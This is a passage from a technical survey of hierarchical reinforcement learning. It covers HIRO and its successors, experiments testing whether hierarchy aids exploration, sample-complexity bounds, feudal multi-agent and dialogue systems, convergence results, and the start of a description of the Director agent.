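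After 10 million steps and five runs, HTB with relabelling succeeded on Ant Fall in 32.8% of attempts, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own version of HIRO. The figures for Ant Push were 14.0% and 0.0%, but the runs varied so much that the two methods may not differ on that task. Removing the one-step updates lowered HTB's success rate on Ant Fall by about 19 percentage points, with or without relabelling.

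Relabelling hurt performance in some settings. On a sparse-reward version of Reacher, a goal-reaching task, HTB succeeded 96.1% of the time without relabelling and only 32.4% with it. A version with neither relabelling nor the one-step updates reached 95.4%, so the updates made little difference on this task. On Ant Push and Ant Fall, relabelling helped or hurt depending on the weight given to the one-step updates. This fits Nachum and colleagues' earlier finding that HIRO could do quite well without its correction.

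Neither of the 2026 methods matches the success rates originally reported for HIRO:

| Agent | Steps | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HIRO, as reported by Nachum and colleagues | 10 million | 92% | 66% |
| HIRO, as run by Srivastava and Jerath | 5 million | 13% | 6% |
| S3 | 5 million | 19% | 37% |
| HIRO, as run by Liu and Jing | 10 million | 0% | 10% |
| HTB | 10 million | 14% | 33% |

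Part of the gap may exist because the 2018 figures describe the best policy found during training. The later teams may also have used different rewards, settings or versions of the tasks. Shorter training doesn't explain the gap, since HIRO originally performed well within a few million steps and Liu and Jing trained their version for the full 10 million. The comparisons within each study are still informative, but they don't establish that managers in 2026 handle changing workers better than the original HIRO did.

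## Tests of whether the hierarchy itself helps, 2008 to 2026

HIRO guided a simulated ant past obstacles where a flat agent failed. But the two agents differed in several ways. HIRO held each command for ten steps, explored by choosing destinations, and gave its worker a separate reward. Researchers have twice tested which differences between hierarchical and flat agents matter, with options in 2008 and with HIRO in 2019. Both times, a flat agent could get most of the benefit by simpler means.

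### Doorways and experience replay, 2008

By the mid-2000s, several algorithms could find subgoals such as doorways while an agent was learning. The agent stored its experience, picked out a subgoal and replayed the stored steps to train an option that led there. It then learned faster than an agent using ordinary Q-learning. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) pointed out that such an agent had two advantages, the option and the replay, and tested them separately.

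One experiment used the 104-square, four-room gridworld from Sutton and colleagues' experiments, with the only reward at a goal near the far corner. Every agent used ordinary Q-learning for the first 20 episodes. One agent then received four options, one for each doorway, and learned their policies by replay. Another agent had no options but made the same number of updates to its ordinary Q-values by replaying its experience. Both improved sharply and by the same amount, so on this task the options added no benefit beyond that of replay.

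When Jong and colleagues gave an agent perfect options from the start, it did worse than plain Q-learning. Until it finds the goal, the agent chooses at random among four single moves and four options. Any option takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. To reach the goal from there, it has to pick single moves at least five times in a row, which happens about once in 32 attempts, and those moves must also go the right way.

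Sutton and colleagues' doorway options had helped from the start in a similar maze. Each of those options worked in only one room, while the 2008 options could return the agent to any doorway from anywhere, which may explain the different results.

The options did help under certain restrictions. An agent that received them after 20 episodes improved rapidly, because by then it had learned values that kept it from using them near the goal. An agent that had them from the start, but couldn't use them in the goal's room, also beat Q-learning. So did an agent that could use only options in the first three rooms and only single moves in the last. This agent had far fewer squares to learn about, since every option left it in a doorway. Dietterich's taxi agent had likewise learned faster only when each of its parts had less to learn.

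With a better exploration method, the options made no difference to learning speed. An agent that starts with high value estimates for every action it hasn't tried will try them all, so it doesn't need a random walk. With such estimates, three agents learned equally fast: one without options, one that learned its options along the way, and one given perfect options, including an option that led straight to the goal. Each still had to try every inferior action often enough to find out that it was inferior.

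The successful restrictions depended on knowing something about the maze or about when to introduce options. Jong and colleagues observed that an agent can hardly discover that it doesn't need to explore three rooms until it has explored them. They suggested that the discovery might help when the agent later meets similar rooms.

### Four explanations for HIRO's success

Neural agents of the late 2010s already used experience replay in both their flat and hierarchical versions, so replay couldn't explain HIRO's advantage. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, HIRO's creators and two colleagues set out four other explanations:

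| | Easier training | Better exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-lasting actions | The manager makes fewer decisions per episode, so news of a reward travels back faster. | Holding a course for several steps takes the ant further than changing direction at every step. |
| More meaningful actions | The value of "go two metres north" is easier to learn than the value of a set of joint torques. | Trying random destinations is more useful than twitching the joints at random. |

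"Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?" (2019) compared agents on four tasks. Ant Maze and Ant Push were the same as in the original HIRO experiments, and in Ant Block and Ant Block Maze the ant had to push a small block to a target. All subgoals were changes in the ant's x and y coordinates, so the agents didn't have to learn a goal space. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five runs per task. HIRO, a version of HIRO with hindsight goals, and an options agent all did well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

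In HIRO, the goal horizon determines both how long the ant pursues each subgoal and how long a stretch of experience the manager learns from. For the first experiment, the researchers split the horizon into two settings, both normally 10, and varied one at a time.

A horizon of 1 was clearly too short for training on Ant Maze and Ant Push, but any longer horizon was enough, with no sign that further increases helped. Longer horizons tended to help exploration on every task except Ant Maze. But an agent that chose a new subgoal at every step still often made real progress, while the flat agents did not, so longer-lasting subgoals explained only part of the difference between hierarchical and flat agents. FuN had also performed surprisingly well with a horizon of one step.

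### A flat agent that borrowed experience

To separate training from exploration, the researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It chose joint torques at every step and learned from a mix of data, 70% from its own attempts and 30% from HIRO's. The shadow agent should have done well if HIRO succeeded because it found useful experience, but should still have struggled if HIRO succeeded because its subgoals made values easier to learn.

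A flat agent trained on HIRO's experience nearly matched HIRO, falling slightly short on Ant Maze. The best version used three-step returns, which add up the rewards of three steps before relying on an estimated Q-value. This gave the flat agent the same advantage that HIRO's manager got from training on longer stretches. A flat agent that used three-step returns without HIRO's experience still failed.

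The shadow agent showed that a flat policy can learn these tasks from suitable data. But a hierarchical agent still had to collect some of that data, so the researchers next tried to replace HIRO's exploration.

### Exploring without a manager

They built two exploration schemes in which no policy gives orders to another. Both used three-step returns.

In *Explore & Exploit*, one agent learns from the environment reward and another learns to reach random destinations. Every few steps, the system hands control to the first agent with probability 0.8 or the second with probability 0.2. Both choose joint torques directly and learn from a shared memory. The destinations drift at random, with a pull back towards the centre, so no part of the system learns which destinations are useful.

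*Switching Ensemble* trains five agents on the environment reward and picks one at random to act every few steps, without setting any destinations. The agents learn somewhat different behavior, so each tends to move the ant along a different path.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse on Ant Block Maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse on Ant Push. Both schemes usually did better when an agent kept control for several steps rather than one.

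The researchers concluded that hierarchy had helped mainly by improving exploration. Meaningful commands made no noticeable difference to training, and the benefit of longer-lasting commands was due to multi-step returns.

Explore & Exploit still uses some feudal ideas. Its exploring agent is effectively a worker, since it earns intrinsic reward for reaching the places it is told to reach, but the scheme has no manager that learns. This makes it close to the comparison missing from the FuN experiments, in which the worker would have pursued randomly chosen goals. Its results are consistent with Dilokthanakul and colleagues' finding that their manager's decisions contributed little.

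One part of the hierarchical design, the use of separate networks for the manager and worker, did help. HIRO did much worse when the researchers merged the two into one network with separate outputs. Merging the networks also hurt both flat schemes, especially Explore & Exploit. Reaching places and solving the task seem different enough that learning one interferes with learning the other.

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* acknowledges that these conclusions cover only a few tasks and designs, all with commands of fixed length. The researchers didn't test whether a trained worker helps on a new task, where a hierarchy might be most useful. They expected that sparser rewards might require other kinds of exploration, such as bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states.

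### *Montezuma's Revenge* without subgoals

Such bonuses had already changed the record on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 2016, before FuN appeared, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind added one to a flat DQN agent. The agent hardly ever sees the same screen twice, so it can't simply count its visits. Instead, a statistical model estimates the probability of a screen just before and just after learning from it, ρ and ρ′. The "pseudo-count" is then

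N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a screen has appeared once in the model's first 100 frames, ρ is 1/100. If it appears again in the next frame, ρ′ is 2/101 and the formula gives N = 1, matching the one earlier appearance. The agent's bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so familiar screens soon add little reward. Unlike an ordinary count, N can be high for a new screen that closely resembles familiar ones.

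Within 50 million frames, this agent was getting through 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without the bonus.

Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not use the statistical model. One network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and falls as the second network trains on similar ones.

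| Agent | Subgoals | Score | Training |
|---|---|---:|---|
| FuN (2017) | Learned | 400, later up to 2,600 | Under 800 million frames for the first 400 points |
| DQN with pseudo-counts (2016) | None | 6,600 in its best run | 100 million frames |
| Flat agent, no bonus (2018) | None | 2,497 | 1.97 billion frames |
| The same agent with random network distillation (2018) | None | 8,152 | 1.97 billion frames |
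| Go-Explore (2019) | Saved states | Over 43,000 | Billions of frames |

The average human score in Burda and colleagues' comparison was 4,753. Their flat agent without a bonus did about as well as FuN, although it used a newer algorithm and learned from a lot of experience. The budgets and versions of the game differ too much for the table to rank the designs precisely, but it shows that an agent without a manager can leave the first room and get much further.

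Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber, addressed a different problem, which is that an agent with a bonus may stop returning to a promising place before it has explored what lies beyond. Go-Explore keeps a list of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It picks one, restores the game to that point, and explores from there with random actions. Afterwards it trains a policy to reproduce the best routes reliably. With some knowledge of the game built in, its average score rose above 650,000.

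Most robots can't restore the world to an earlier state. In a version published in 2021, a goal-conditioned policy travelled back to the chosen situation instead, and this agent averaged nearly 98,000 points. The policy acts as the worker, and the manager is a rule that picks where to go but doesn't learn.

By 2022, an agent without subgoals could pass the average human score on all 57 standard Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, within 390 million frames. Hierarchy therefore no longer looks necessary for that game. These results don't show that subgoals are useless, however, because a hierarchical agent could use the same bonuses, as Vezhnevets and colleagues had suggested for FuN.

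### When a hierarchy should need less data

Theorists have studied this question by calculating how much experience an agent needs to learn a near-optimal policy. Emma Brunskill and Lihong Li gave the first formal analysis for options in *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2014). In such bounds, the data needed grows with the number of choices and the number of decisions in an episode. A hierarchy can therefore help if there are fewer options than primitive actions, or if each option lasts more than one step. This assumes that the agent already has good options.

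*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that shows how large the effect could be. The number of samples a manager needs is proportional to

|S| |G| |Ω| / [ (1 − γⁿ)³ ε² ]

Here |S| is the number of states, |G| the number of final goals, |Ω| the number of possible commands, *n* the number of steps each command lasts, and ε the acceptable error. With γ = 0.99, raising *n* from 1 to 10 divides the requirement by about 870, not counting the worker's training.

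Too many commands can cancel this gain, so a hierarchy helps only if a few commands cover the behaviour that matters. For example, if there are four primitive actions and a separate command for every possible sequence of ten, |Ω| grows from 4 to about a million, and the manager needs about 300 times as much data as a flat agent.

*Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* analyses regret, the reward an agent loses while it is learning. Apart from a term for how much the options' rewards and durations vary, its bound grows with

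D S √(A n)

where *S* is now the number of states in which the agent makes decisions, *A* the number of choices, *n* the number of decisions, and *D* the time it takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Options that last four steps cut *n* to a quarter and so halve the bound, provided they don't increase the other terms. Options that overshoot many places can increase *D*, because the agent needs longer to get to those places.

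### Rooms that repeat

A stronger argument for hierarchy is that large problems often contain the same small problem many times. In 2020, Wen, Precup and colleagues, in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this is worth. They divide the states into regions, such as the rooms of a building. *M* is the number of states in the largest region, including the exits just outside it, and *K* is the number of different kinds of region. For an agent that knows the division and which regions are alike, the regret bound falls in proportion from

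|S| to M√K

For a building with 100 rooms of four kinds, where each room has 25 squares and up to four exits, |S| = 2,500, M = 29 and M√K = 58, so the bound is 43 times smaller. Total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the agent would need about 1,850 (43²) times fewer episodes to guarantee the same average loss.

Wen and colleagues state two conditions for large gains:

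- The regions must be small or repeat often, so that MK ≪ |S|. In the example, MK is 116.
- There must be few exits compared with states, |E| ≪ |S|. This mainly saves computation, because the agent can plan a route from exit to exit instead of from square to square.

If all 100 rooms were different, M√K would be 290 and the first condition would fail. The bound would still be about nine times smaller than the flat one, because the agent would know that no single move could take it beyond the room's exits.

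The agent in this proof samples a plausible model of the building, plans in it, acts, and updates its beliefs, without needing a manager or a worker. What it learns in one room applies to every room of the same kind. The saving comes from knowing that rooms repeat, and a flat policy can use that knowledge too.

Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), studied a manager and worker that learn together. They derived a lower bound, which is the amount of data that even the best algorithm needs on the hardest problems of a given size. For a flat agent it is proportional to

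|S| |A| H²

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. For the hierarchy it is proportional to the larger of

|S_w| |G| |A| H_w² and |S_m| |G| H_m²

The first term is for the worker and the second is for the manager. S_w and S_m are the states that the worker and the manager distinguish, respectively, G is now the set of subgoals, H_w is the number of steps per subgoal, and H_m is the number of subgoals per episode.

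Suppose the worker in the 100-room building sees only its position in a room, the manager sees only which room it is in, and all the rooms are identical. The worker has four moves, the manager chooses among four exits, and there are 20 subgoals of 20 steps each. The flat figure is 2,500 × 4 × 400² = 1.6 billion. Each of the hierarchy's two terms is 160,000, which is 10,000 times smaller. With four different room layouts, the worker must distinguish 100 positions, and the advantage falls to a factor of 2,500.

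The condition for a large gain is therefore that neither level has a problem nearly as large as the original:

max( |S_w| |G| |A| H_w², |S_m| |G| H_m² ) ≪ |S| |A| H²

Dividing the work evenly helps, as does having few subgoals, since |G| appears in both terms. However, a lower bound shows only how much room there is for improvement. Robert and colleagues didn't prove that any algorithm achieves the saving.

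They also tested a simple algorithm that updates the manager only when the worker reaches its subgoal, much like Dayan and Hinton's rule of learning only from obedient sub-managers. In mazes with 4 or 16 identical rooms, the algorithm did little better than flat Q-learning, but its advantage grew as the mazes got larger, up to 1,024 rooms. Varying the room layouts slowed the hierarchical agent in small mazes but barely affected the flat agent, which already had to learn every room separately. The test supports the theory, although it doesn't separate the manager's contribution from the benefit of sharing knowledge between rooms.

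### Guarantees for learning both levels together

Some later results are upper bounds, which guarantee that a particular algorithm will succeed with a given amount of data. *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Drappo, Robert and colleagues, 2025) analyses a manager and worker with sparse reward and a known division of the problem. The proof assumes that the best worker for a subgoal always reaches it and that there is no reward on the way.

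Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, relaxed those assumptions. When both levels learn together, the manager can learn the right values only if the results of its commands settle down as the worker improves. Suppose a worker's intrinsic return falls short of the best possible by Δ. They require that:

- The worker ends up in nearly the same places as the best worker would: ‖P − P\*‖ ≤ 2Δ, where P and P\* are the probabilities of ending in each state and the bars add up the differences.
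- It collects nearly the same environment reward as the best worker would: |R − R\*| ≤ Δ, where R and R\* are the expected rewards along the way.

A worker can easily break the first condition. Suppose it earns 1 for leaving by the left door and 0.99 for leaving by the right. If it always goes right, its return is only 0.01 below the best possible, but it always ends up in the wrong place. Its probabilities of leaving by each door differ from the best worker's by a total of 2, while the condition allows 0.02. A worker can also break the condition by wandering off whenever it can no longer reach its subgoal.

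When both conditions hold and an episode's total reward can't exceed 1, the number of episodes needed is at most proportional to

|S_w| |A| H_m² H_w² / ε²

The bound for a comparable flat algorithm is |S_m| times larger, or 100 times larger in the 100-room building. This is the clearest theoretical support so far for using a hierarchy when reward is sparse.

Hierarchy's advantage is less certain when reward is plentiful. The hierarchical bound is then lower than the flat one only if H_w² < |S_m|, where H_w is the number of steps per subgoal and |S_m| is the number of rooms. With 20 steps per subgoal and 100 rooms, H_w² is 400, so the hierarchical bound is four times as high as the flat one.

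In experiments with 4 to 324 rooms of nine squares each, the hierarchical algorithm's training time grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat algorithm became too slow to run at 121 rooms. As in the earlier work, only the hierarchical algorithm used the fact that all rooms work the same way. Jonsson and colleagues measure success against the best hierarchical policy, which may be worse than the best flat one.

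They don't know of any problem that meets their conditions unless the best worker for each subgoal always ends in a single state. A simulated ant doesn't meet this requirement. They suggest that hierarchy may save data only with such subgoals, unless someone finds other conditions under which it does.

Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, describe the useful structure in terms of compression. When the solutions to a task reuse the same few sequences of moves, they can be described briefly using those sequences, and ready-made skills can speed up learning; skills help less when the solutions have little in common. Their theory, which covers deterministic tasks with sparse reward, suggests that skills benefit exploration more than learning from existing experience, which agrees with the results of the ant experiments.

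### Whether a hierarchy repays its cost

Klissarov and colleagues answer the negative results by arguing that a hierarchy is an assumption about the problem, so it should help when the assumption fits and hurt otherwise. For example, an agent with a ready-made skill for opening doors can skip learning the arm movements, but it may get stuck at a door that needs an unusual push.

A hierarchical agent typically gives up some final performance to learn from less experience. It may also use extra computation to find skills or plan with them. Comparing only the final scores of two agents can therefore miss the reason for using a hierarchy.

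The remaining cost is that of discovering the hierarchy. If discovery takes *D* steps, and each task then takes *h* steps instead of the flat agent's *f*, the hierarchy pays for itself after

D / (f − h) tasks

Suppose learning the hierarchy takes D = 3 million samples, and each task then takes h = 400,000 samples with the hierarchy, compared with f = 1 million for a flat agent. The hierarchy breaks even after five tasks. In an experiment on a single task, the hierarchical agent would need more than three times as much data as the flat one. In 2014, Brunskill and Li presented an algorithm that looks for options to reduce the total data an agent needs over a lifetime of tasks.

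This is a fair objection to the ant experiments, which trained each agent for one task. It is also consistent with the results from Dayan and Hinton's maze and from option-critic, where the hierarchical agents recovered well after the goal moved. The argument about whether a hierarchy fits the problem is harder to test, because anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying that it didn't fit. Quantities such as M√K make the argument easier to test, since researchers can calculate them before training, but only for problems whose regions they already know.

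## Managers with several workers, 2018 to 2026

In most of the hierarchies described so far, only one worker acts at a time. When several workers act at once, the manager also has to coordinate them, so a hierarchy can help with coordination as well as exploration.

A simple game shows why coordination is hard to learn. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If the second player chooses A 80% of the time, the first should choose B, which earns 0.8 on average, while A earns 0.2. But the second player is also learning, and once it starts to prefer B, the first player's estimates are wrong. The same problem arose in HIRO, where the worker changed while the manager was learning, and it arises among several workers that learn at the same time.

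In the version that Ahilan and Dayan analyse, the first player is a manager who sends the second player a goal, which determines that player's reward. If the goal is A, the second player earns 1 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B, whatever the manager chooses. The second player now has a fixed problem and should always choose A. The manager still earns the original reward, so it should choose B. If the manager sends B as the goal instead, the two choices are reversed, which is just as good.

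### Messages that set the worker's reward

Ahilan and Dayan built a learning system on this principle in 2019 and called it Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies (FMH). Dayan was returning to his own idea after more than 25 years. They gave one manager several workers to remove what they call the idea's "too many chiefs" inefficiency.

Their main test is a task called Cooperative Communication. A listener has to move to one of several coloured landmarks but doesn't know which. A speaker sees the colour of the correct landmark and can send messages, but it can't move or see the listener. In the original task, both agents earn more the closer the listener is to the correct landmark, and they have to work out for themselves what the messages mean.

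In FMH, the speaker is the manager and the listener is the worker. The designers decide in advance which message stands for which landmark. If the manager names landmark *m*, the worker's reward at each step is proportional to

−‖ x − l_m ‖

where x is the worker's position and l_m is the landmark's. Suppose the worker is 5 units from the blue landmark and the manager names blue, although red is correct. Moving one unit towards blue improves the worker's distance from 5 to 4 and earns it more reward, even if it takes the worker further from red. Only the manager's reward depends on the correct landmark.

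Both agents learn with DDPG, the off-policy method from which HIRO's TD3 developed, and each uses only its own observations and actions. For the first 10,000 episodes, only the worker learns, while the untrained manager picks landmarks roughly evenly. In the 12-landmark task, the manager also has to repeat each message for 8 steps of a 25-step episode, because an untrained manager would otherwise keep changing its orders before the worker could carry them out.

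### More landmarks and more listeners

Ahilan and Dayan compared FMH with plain DDPG and MADDPG, with all agents sharing the environment reward in both. In MADDPG, each agent's value network receives the observations and actions of every agent during training. This makes the network less affected by changes in the other agents' behaviour, but it requires access to every agent's data.

The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training, after 100,000 episodes. Values closer to zero are better. The last column is for an agent that simply goes to the middle of the landmarks.

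| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Middle |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

On the smallest task, MADDPG matched FMH's score and converged in less than half as many episodes. FMH's advantage appeared as the number of landmarks or listeners grew. With ten listeners, both other systems did worse than a policy of going to the middle.

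The shared reward is one likely reason. It is an average over the listeners, so if one of ten moves a unit closer to its target, the distance term improves by only 0.1. The other nine may easily change that term by more in the same step. An FMH worker's reward depends only on its own distance from its landmark.

Repeating the messages mattered more than training the worker first. On the 12-landmark task, FMH still beat both other systems without the early training, but it only matched MADDPG without repeated messages. Repeating messages didn't help MADDPG, whose messages had no fixed meaning. In FeUdal Networks, by contrast, cutting the goal horizon to one step did comparatively little harm.

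In a second task, three agents had to cover three target landmarks and ignore three decoys, while a manager that couldn't move told them where to go. FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and MADDPG's agents collided over four times as often. Part of the difference in collisions may be because FMH penalized only the agents that collided, while in the other systems all agents shared the penalty. The penalty means that FMH's workers weren't rewarded purely for obeying the manager either.

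When one of the three agents was lighter and faster than the others, the manager learned to send it to the distant target. It did so every time in tests with two nearby targets and one distant one.

### Which results depend on reward hiding

Reward hiding most clearly helps the worker early in training. With 12 landmarks, an untrained manager names the wrong one about 11 times out of 12, so a worker that learned from the environment reward would have little incentive to follow its messages. FMH's worker was rewarded for obeying the manager, so its performance rose while the manager was still untrained. The manager improved soon afterwards, until it named the correct landmark every time. From then on, the worker's reward and the environment reward favoured the same behaviour.

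The final scores are weaker evidence for reward hiding, because FMH's designers had also fixed the meaning of its messages, while the agents in the other systems had to invent a code. Ahilan and Dayan didn't test a worker that earned reward from both its manager and the environment. The agents also didn't have to search for a rare reward in Cooperative Communication, since its reward changes with distance at every step.

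Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly what happens when workers receive the environment reward. In their foraging task, ten agents gather resources on a grid. An agent can consume a resource for an immediate individual reward or deliver it to a fixed place, which prolongs the episode and may eventually earn more.

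One manager sends each worker a goal every five steps. The goals are vectors with no preset meaning, and the worker's reward for each step is

[ R + γV(s′) − V(s) ] / 5

R is the environment reward the worker collected over the five steps, and V is the manager's value estimate. The part in brackets is the manager's advantage.

Suppose γ is close to 1. Consuming a resource earns a reward of 4 and leaves V unchanged, while delivering it earns no reward but raises V by 5. The advantage is 4 for consuming and 5 for delivering, so the worker should deliver. If the worker also receives the environment reward directly, the totals over these five steps become 8 and 5, and consuming looks better.

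Marzi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The scores are averages over eight runs:

| Worker's reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manager's advantage | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| Advantage plus environment reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| Environment reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 |

On the easy version, the first two rows differ by no more than the variation between runs, but on the hard version the direct reward reduced the agents' score by two-thirds. In another task, where teams of three to seven robots explored a grid, all three kinds of reward gave similar results.

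This is only a partial test of Dayan and Hinton's rule. The workers don't see the raw environment reward, but their own reward is calculated from it, and they aren't rewarded for carrying out a particular command. Marzi and colleagues prove that these rewards are aligned with the overall task if the discount factors are close to 1 and each level learns while the others stay fixed. In practice, they trained all levels at once. They built on *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which treats the parts of a single agent as the workers and gives the difficulty of training the levels together as its main limitation.

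Hiding the environment's reward from workers isn't always best. In a gridworld with a single worker, Manenti and Iannelli found that adding some of this reward to the worker's own sped up learning. The environment gave reward only for reaching the final goal, so the worker couldn't make quick gains that conflicted with the task, as workers could in the foraging task.

### A dialogue system that shares one reward

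In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management in Large Domains* (2018), Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues had already used the feudal division of labour without a separate reward for obedience. Their system helps a user choose something from a database, such as a restaurant or a laptop, by asking about "slots", properties like the area or type of food.

At each turn, a master policy decides whether to gather or provide information. If it decides to gather, a second network scores the possible questions for every slot, and the system asks the one with the highest score. If it decides to provide, a third network chooses what to do. With 11 slots, a flat agent has 38 actions, while the master policy has two and the slot network scores four for each slot.

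The hierarchy divides each decision into two steps but has no temporal abstraction, because both levels choose again at every turn. It also has no intrinsic reward. Every network learns from the same sparse reward, which is 20 for a successful dialogue and 0 for a failed one, minus the dialogue's length.

After 4,000 training dialogues, the feudal system beat a flat agent on all 18 benchmark tasks. Both used the same hand-designed slot features, so this is fairly good evidence that splitting the decision helped by itself. On one of the larger tasks, with 11 slots and some errors in understanding the user, the feudal system scored 9.8, compared with 6.0 for the flat agent and 8.7 for a handwritten policy. It did worse than the best earlier learning methods on four tasks. Three of these used the same settings, under which it tended to repeat a wrong action until the user gave up.

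A later version, described in *What Does The User Want?* (2021), brought back a separate reward. The paper argues that the final outcome is a poor measure of the quality of the questions, because it depends mainly on the policy that provides information. The question-asking policy therefore earns an intrinsic reward at each turn for how much it finds out about the user's wishes, even if the dialogue later fails. Like reward hiding, this keeps one part of the system from being penalized for another's mistakes. But the policy would earn this reward whether or not a manager had asked for the information.

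### When a manager's learning settles down

The convergence proof by Carvalho and colleagues covers the simplest case, with one manager and one worker. Carvalho's short summary for AIhub, *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), describes the manager and worker as an agent that sets goals for another instance of itself. The original paper won an outstanding paper award at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023.

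The proof treats each level as a separate Markov decision process. Let P be the table of probabilities that the worker moves from one state to another in a single step while pursuing a given goal. After each step, the worker carries on with probability γ, and otherwise the manager takes over. The probabilities of where the worker will be when the manager next chooses are then

(1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which corresponds to staying put. This expression changes smoothly with P, and P changes smoothly with the worker's policy. If the worker's policy settles down, the manager's problem must therefore settle down too.

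Suppose the worker reaches its subgoal with probability *p* on each step and then stays there. The probability that it is at the subgoal when the manager next chooses is then γp / (1 − γ + γp). With γ = 0.9, this is 0.47 for *p* = 0.1, 0.82 for *p* = 0.5 and 0.89 for *p* = 0.9. As *p* approaches its final value, this probability approaches its own final value too.

The second half of the proof shows that Q-learning still converges when its problem changes in this way. Each update shrinks the expected error as usual, except for an extra error caused by the change in the problem, and this extra error fades to zero. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and it requires finite sets of states, actions and goals, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a manager that keeps trying every goal in every state.

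According to Carvalho's summary, Q-learning converges to the correct solution at every level. For the manager, "correct" means the best choice of goals given the worker's final policy, even if the worker's reward has led it to learn a poor policy.

This theorem covers one manager and one worker, so it doesn't address workers that disturb each other. The smoothness argument should extend to several workers, since the manager's problem would depend smoothly on all their policies. The assumption that those policies converge is harder to justify. Carvalho and colleagues can rely on standard convergence results because their worker's problem is fixed, but when several workers learn together, each one's problem depends on what the others do. FMH's rewards for obedience reduce this dependence, although workers can still collide.

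### Learning the worker's job by imitation

A worker that has stopped learning automatically meets the convergence condition. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) trained the worker in advance by imitation and used reinforcement learning only for the manager. The manager and worker are parts of a single agent, which shares its environment with a teammate it doesn't control. The teammate may have different goals, so the manager has to decide when cooperation is worthwhile.

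In one of their tasks, two agents move around a grid. A corner gives a reward of 1 to an agent that values it, but only if both agents go there. The centre gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. The right choice depends on whether the two agents value any of the same corners. The agent receives a noisy cue about its teammate's goals.

The method, called GRILL, has two stages:

1. The researchers record other agents, which follow simple rules, and cut the recordings into short stretches. One network gives each stretch a label, and another learns to predict the recorded actions from the observations and the label. A third predicts the final observation from the first one and the label, which encourages the labels to describe where the agent was going. The action predictor becomes the worker.
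2. The manager learns by a policy gradient method which label to give the worker in each situation. It learns from the environment reward.

Unlike Dayan and Hinton's workers, GRILL's worker receives no reward. It also learns without labels for the recorded agents' goals. Taylor-Davies and colleagues reasoned that the best way to reach a goal is the same for every agent, while the best choice of goal depends on which other agents are present. Imitation can therefore teach the worker how to reach goals even when the recorded agents had different preferences.

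GRILL earned more reward than three flat agents in the grid task and in a harder foraging task, across 20 training runs each. In the foraging task, it pursued a worthwhile goal more than 90% of the time, whether or not the two agents' goals overlapped. Its remaining weakness was that it cooperated too little. When the agents shared goals, it passed up joint opportunities slightly more often than the flat agents did.

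In the foraging task, a version that also learned to predict the teammate's actions did 5.5% better when the cue about the teammate's goals was clear, 95.2% better when it was very noisy, and 142.6% better when there was no cue.

GRILL's advantage over the flat agents could come from the demonstrations as much as from having a manager choose goals. Taylor-Davies and colleagues counted the recorded steps as part of GRILL's training, so it didn't have more experience in total. But the flat agents had no recordings of competent behaviour to imitate, and the researchers didn't test a flat agent that started by copying the same recordings.

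## Managers that plan in learned models or from recorded data, 2022 to 2026

GRILL's worker learned from recordings instead of by trial and error. Director trains both levels of a single agent, the manager and the worker, inside a learned model of the environment, and HIQL trains both on a fixed set of recordings.

In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022), Hafner, Lee and colleagues developed Director partly in response to FeUdal Networks (FuN). FuN's worker received the environment reward as well as its intrinsic reward, so they questioned the benefit of its manager. Director restores Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding by rewarding its worker only for reaching the manager's goals.

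### Practising in a learned model

Director has four parts, which all learn at the same time:

1. The world model turns camera images and past actions into a latent state of 1,024 numbers. It learns to predict the next latent state and the reward, and to reconstruct the image from the latent state.
2. The goal autoencoder compresses a latent state into a short code and learns to turn the code back into the state.
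3. The manager picks a code every eight steps, and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into a full latent state, which is the goal.
4. The worker sees the current latent state and the goal, and chooses the actions.

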